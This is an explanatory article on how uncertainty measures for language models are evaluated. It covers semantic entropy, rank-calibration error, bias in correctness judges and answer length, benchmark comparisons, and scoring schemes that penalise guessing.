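Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, and the negative logarithm of this product is a common uncertainty measure. It needs no extra samples, but it grows with the length of the answer. If every word has a probability of 0.9, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.9 and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, although neither answer is more doubtful than the other. Perplexity, a related measure, averages over the tokens to reduce this effect.

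Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. Evaluators sample several answers to the same question and use a second model to group those with the same meaning. If group c has probability p_c, the semantic entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c. Suppose ten sampled answers all have different wordings, but seven name Canberra and three name Sydney. If each group's probability is its share of the samples, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 nats, the same as if the answers had named ten different cities.

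Stated confidence is the number a model outputs when prompted to rate its certainty, for example from 0 to 100. Collecting it requires only the model's text output. The number depends on the wording of the prompt and may not match the model's token probabilities. In a variant called P(True), the prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true, and the confidence is the probability the model assigns to the reply that it is.

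Other measures use the similarities between sampled answers. Deg is one minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself, and EigV roughly counts the distinct meanings. If two answers have similarity 1 when they name the same city and 0 otherwise, the ten samples above have a Deg of 0.42 and an EigV of 2. Their semantic entropy was 0.61, and the three numbers can't be compared directly.

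### What Huang and colleagues require of an evaluation

Evaluators often start by giving each answer a correctness score. One popular score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. Its F1 version balances the share of the answer's words that match against the share of the reference's words that match. AUROC requires each answer to be labelled right or wrong, so evaluators pick a cut-off and count every answer that scores above it as right.

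Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, showed how much the cut-off can matter. They tested six uncertainty measures on GPT-3.5-turbo with 11,322 trivia questions. Sequence likelihood looked worse than the other measures when the cut-off was below 0.2 and better than them when it was above 0.8, even though the answers and the uncertainties were the same. There seems to be no principled way to choose the cut-off.

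They draw three requirements from this and similar problems:

- An evaluation should not depend on an arbitrary cut-off for correctness.
- It should work for measures with any range of values.
- It should separate the quality of the measure from the quality of the model's answers.

The example for the last requirement is a model whose answers all have correctness scores between 0.9 and 1. Accuracy after declining the most uncertain answers will be high whichever uncertainty measure is used, so a metric based on that accuracy would make a useless measure look good.

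Jaeger and colleagues asked for nearly the opposite because they wanted to evaluate complete systems. Huang and colleagues want to assess a measure that someone may later use with a different model. They say their list may be incomplete.

### Rank-calibration

Their proposal starts from the idea that answers with higher uncertainty should be worse on average. Write r(u) for the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. A measure is rank-calibrated if r(u) falls as u rises. The share of answers with uncertainty of at most u then equals the share whose expected correctness is at least r(u). The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between these two shares:

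RCE = E |P(r(U′) ≥ r(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U)|,

where U and U′ are the uncertainties of two answers drawn independently. In practice, evaluators sort the answers into equal-sized bins by uncertainty. They rank the bins once by average uncertainty and once by average correctness, then compare the ranks.

The measures from the running example have these values:

| Measure | AUROC | ECE | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
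| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.366 | 0 |
| C | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.576 | 0.48 |

B's overconfidence doesn't count against it, because only the order of its two values matters. For right-or-wrong answers, Huang and colleagues prove that a measure is rank-calibrated exactly when some strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence. They also prove that a measure can have any combination of RCE and ECE values above 0 and up to 0.5, so neither error predicts the other.

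Unlike AUROC, rank-calibration concerns averages. It requires only that C's less certain group be right less often than its more certain group, which is true even though each group mixes right and wrong answers. RCE therefore can't distinguish C from B, which separates every wrong answer from the right ones.

RCE also handles ties poorly. A gets a perfect RCE of 0 because it gives every answer the same value. Adding a tiny random amount to each value would raise A's RCE to 0.5, the figure Huang and colleagues give for a continuous measure that contains no information. The same change would raise B's RCE to 0.26 and C's to 0.25, so B would score slightly worse than C even though B separates right from wrong answers perfectly. B's RCE would rise because uncertainty would vary among its right answers while their correctness stayed at 1. Graded correctness scores make ties in correctness rarer,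 but RCE seems safest as a supplement to AUROC or a risk-coverage curve.

Rank-calibration doesn't need the cut-off, but it still depends on the choice of correctness score. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-chat, an early open model from Meta, on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. Deg's RCE was 0.067 when they used a language model called BERT to score how similar the answer was to the reference, and 0.292 when they used METEOR, which mainly matches words.

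The best measure also depended on the dataset. With ROUGE-L as the score, sequence likelihood had an RCE of 0.053 on SQuAD, compared with 0.179 for Deg. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, sequence likelihood had an RCE of 0.211, compared with 0.035 for Deg.

### When the measure and the judge share a bias

Every correctness score makes mistakes, and some of these mistakes are fairly harmless. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens to AUROC when the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty measure. Let a be the share of answers judged right that really are right, and b the share judged wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

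measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. All the measures look weaker than they are, but with enough data they stay in the right order.

The order of the measures can change if something, often answer length, affects both the evaluator's mistakes and the uncertainty. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Only one of the six words matches, so the ROUGE-L F1 score is 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1), or 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.5, the evaluator marks this correct answer wrong. Sequence probability also gives it more uncertainty than the one-word answer, so the measure gets credit for detecting a nonexistent error.

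With a cut-off of 0.2, the same answer counts as right and the measure loses that credit. This may partly explain why sequence likelihood looked poor at low cut-offs and good at high ones in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with seven correctness judges, four data sets, four models and eight uncertainty methods. Five of the judges compared words or numerical representations of the text. The other two were AlignScore, a language model trained to check whether one text supports another, and a larger language model prompted to compare each answer with the reference. The models under test had about seven billion parameters each and answered in a short, complete sentence, a style that word-overlap scores handle badly.

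The ranking of the methods changed with the judge. Sequence probability, perplexity and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal states) moved the most. Two baselines that used only the length of the answer did about as well as proper uncertainty measures under most of the word-based and representation-based judges, but came last under the two language-model judges.

Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers to find out which judges were reliable. The language-model judges matched the human assessments most closely. Several others matched them well only at certain cut-offs, and the best cut-off varied between data sets.

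Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as judge, with some warnings. If the same model also helps compute the uncertainty, its mistakes may affect both sides of the comparison. A judge might also respond to vocabulary or writing style, which could favour measures based on a model's stated confidence. The human check covered only one model's answers to questions with a single short answer, so it's weak evidence about essays or summaries. Santilli and colleagues advise checking any judge against people before using it on a new task.

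Rank-calibration doesn't protect against this problem. If longer answers get both higher uncertainty and lower ROUGE-L scores, average measured correctness falls as uncertainty rises, and the rank-calibration error (RCE) looks good because of answer length.

Longer answers can also be more likely to contain errors. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used answers based on supplied documents, in which people had marked every unsupported passage. For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers with at least one such passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Using only the token count to predict which answers had one gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty measures they tested on that model and task. A longer answer has more passages that could be unsupported, and a single one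 was enough for the answer to count as a failure.

Among answers of similar length, the token count was only slightly better than chance. Every comparison should therefore include a length baseline, but a good result for that baseline doesn't prove that the judge is biased.

### Whether the same methods win on ranking, calibration and coverage

Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. They grouped their metrics under ranking, calibration and "coverage", by which they mean AURC, not the share of answer sets that contain the truth. Deg and EigV had the best overall ranks, averaged over four small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Deg and EigV led on ranking and AURC, while Deg and ConU, a method based on conformal prediction, led on calibration.

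The averages hide a lot, however. On trivia questions with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, each metric picked a different winner:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector | 0.582 | 0.191 | 0.258 |
| EigV | 0.573 | 0.060 | 0.210 |
| Deg | 0.573 | 0.193 | 0.210 |
| ConU | 0.571 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Ecc | 0.484 | 0.027 | 0.265 |

BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's assessment of its own answer. Ecc is another measure of how widely the samples differ. It had the lowest calibration error but ranked answers slightly worse than chance. Measure A in the running example similarly had low calibration error but ranked answers poorly.

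Deg and EigV both had an AUROC of only 0.41 with DeepSeek-V3 on programming problems, where unit tests rather than a judge decide whether an answer is right. With just 164 problems, the standard error was about 0.05, but it's hard to call either method consistently best after this result.

Letting the Qwen3 and Llama models write out their reasoning before answering also changed how the uncertainty measures ranked. The probability of the whole sequence fell ten places in the overall ranking, and semantic entropy rose six.

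Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower average uncertainty, and interpreted this as better calibration. That doesn't follow, since measure B has low average uncertainty but is badly calibrated.

The choice of task mattered even more in the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues. Besides faithfulness to documents, they tested short factual answers, long factual answers and refusals to describe things that don't exist. They ranked the 46 measures by AUROC and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Average agreement between tasks for the same model was only 0.09 to 0.13, so a measure's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. Agreement between models on the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.71.

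The comparison covered only three small, older models, because only those had answers that people had annotated, so the top-ranked measures may not rank highest on current systems. The set of measures at the bottom of the ranking changed less than the set at the top. In most of the 12 combinations of model and task, the five worst measures included those based on how unusual an answer's internal representation is.

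Their results give some support for using language models as judges. They repeated the three factual and refusal tasks with a second judge from a different model family. The two judges scored long answers differently, but the comparison between uncertainty measures hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than a check against human judgments, because two judges can still share a bias.

For reasoning models, stated confidence and agreement between samples both take little compute to measure, and they may work better together than either does alone. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested three open models on 17 sets of questions. They took the most common answer among several samples and compared the average stated confidence in it with the share of samples that gave it. The table shows the average AUROC.

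| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

With two samples, the average of agreement and stated confidence beat either signal alone with eight. One likely reason is that agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many ties for stated confidence to break. Comparing different numbers of samples is slightly unfair, because the most common answer, and so the set of errors, can change as samples are added. But the average also clearly beat both signals when all three used two samples.

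Stated confidence ranked near the bottom in the larger benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, where most of the other methods were trained on labelled answers. It therefore looks like a good choice mainly for people without such labels.

Del and colleagues deliberately left calibration out because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement is coarse. Their results therefore support using the combined signal to decide which answers to check first, but not treating it as a probability.

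### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can have a good uncertainty measure and still never decline a question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary benchmarks encourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. Developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to get models that guess.

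Under such grading, a system cannot raise its score by using an uncertainty measure to decide which answers to decline. In the running example, the system answers all ten questions and gets six right, for a score of 6. If it uses measure C to decline the five answers with a confidence of 0.4, it gives four right answers and one wrong one, and its score falls to 4. If it uses measure B to decline exactly the four wrong answers, its score stays at 6.

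Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. Someone whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 1, answering everything in the running example scores 2, using C to decline five answers scores 3, and using B to decline the four errors scores 6.

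Penalties for wrong answers can also change how models rank. Suppose model X answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model Y gets 55 right and 15 wrong and declines 30. X scores higher under ordinary grading, but Y scores higher when the penalty per wrong answer exceeds 0.2. *UtilityBench* produced a reversal of this kind between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

A penalty that is too high for the intended use favors models that decline too often. At a penalty of 9, X scores −300 and Y scores −80, so both lose to a model that declines every question. That ranking may be right for drug doses, but it would be clearly wrong for a pub quiz. Stating the threshold in the question helps because a model can then adapt to it. A good model should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises.

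Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, rather than leaving uncertainty to a few specialised tests. This seems right if developers mostly compete on the main benchmarks. But scoring a model on whether it answers or declines shows only whether its confidence was above or below the threshold. Someone who needs to know whether answers given with 0.6 confidence are correct 60% of the time has to test the confidence values directly.

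### Asking questions and explaining doubt

All these tests assume a fixed question and a final answer. In a conversation, the model can act on its uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci therefore argued in a 2025 position paper that research on language-model agents should pay more attention to missing information, follow-up questions and ways of expressing uncertainty richer than a number.

Suppose a user asks who won the final without naming the sport or the year. If three finals are equally likely and the model knows all three winners, a guess will be wrong two times in three. Asking "Which final?" removes the doubt, so it is worthwhile whenever the interruption is less than two thirds as bad as a wrong answer. Now suppose the user names the final, but the model has no idea which of three teams won. The model is just as uncertain, but asking the user won't help. It should look up the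 result or say that it doesn't know.

An uncertainty measure for an agent should distinguish these two cases, which a single total uncertainty score can't do. The usual split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't reliably distinguish them either, because uncertainty about the user's meaning looks aleatoric if the model can see only the question, but becomes epistemic once the model can ask for clarification. Evaluators could test a measure by giving models a mixture of complete and incomplete questions and counting wrong final answers and unnecessary clarifying questions.

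Words can also show which part of an answer is uncertain. A user who reads "I'm sure it was the 1998 final, but I may have the score wrong" knows to check the score, which a confidence of 0.6 for the whole answer would not show. But people read words like "probably" differently. To test calibration for the person who has to act on the answer, one could ask readers what probability they infer from the model's wording and compare it with how often the claims are right.
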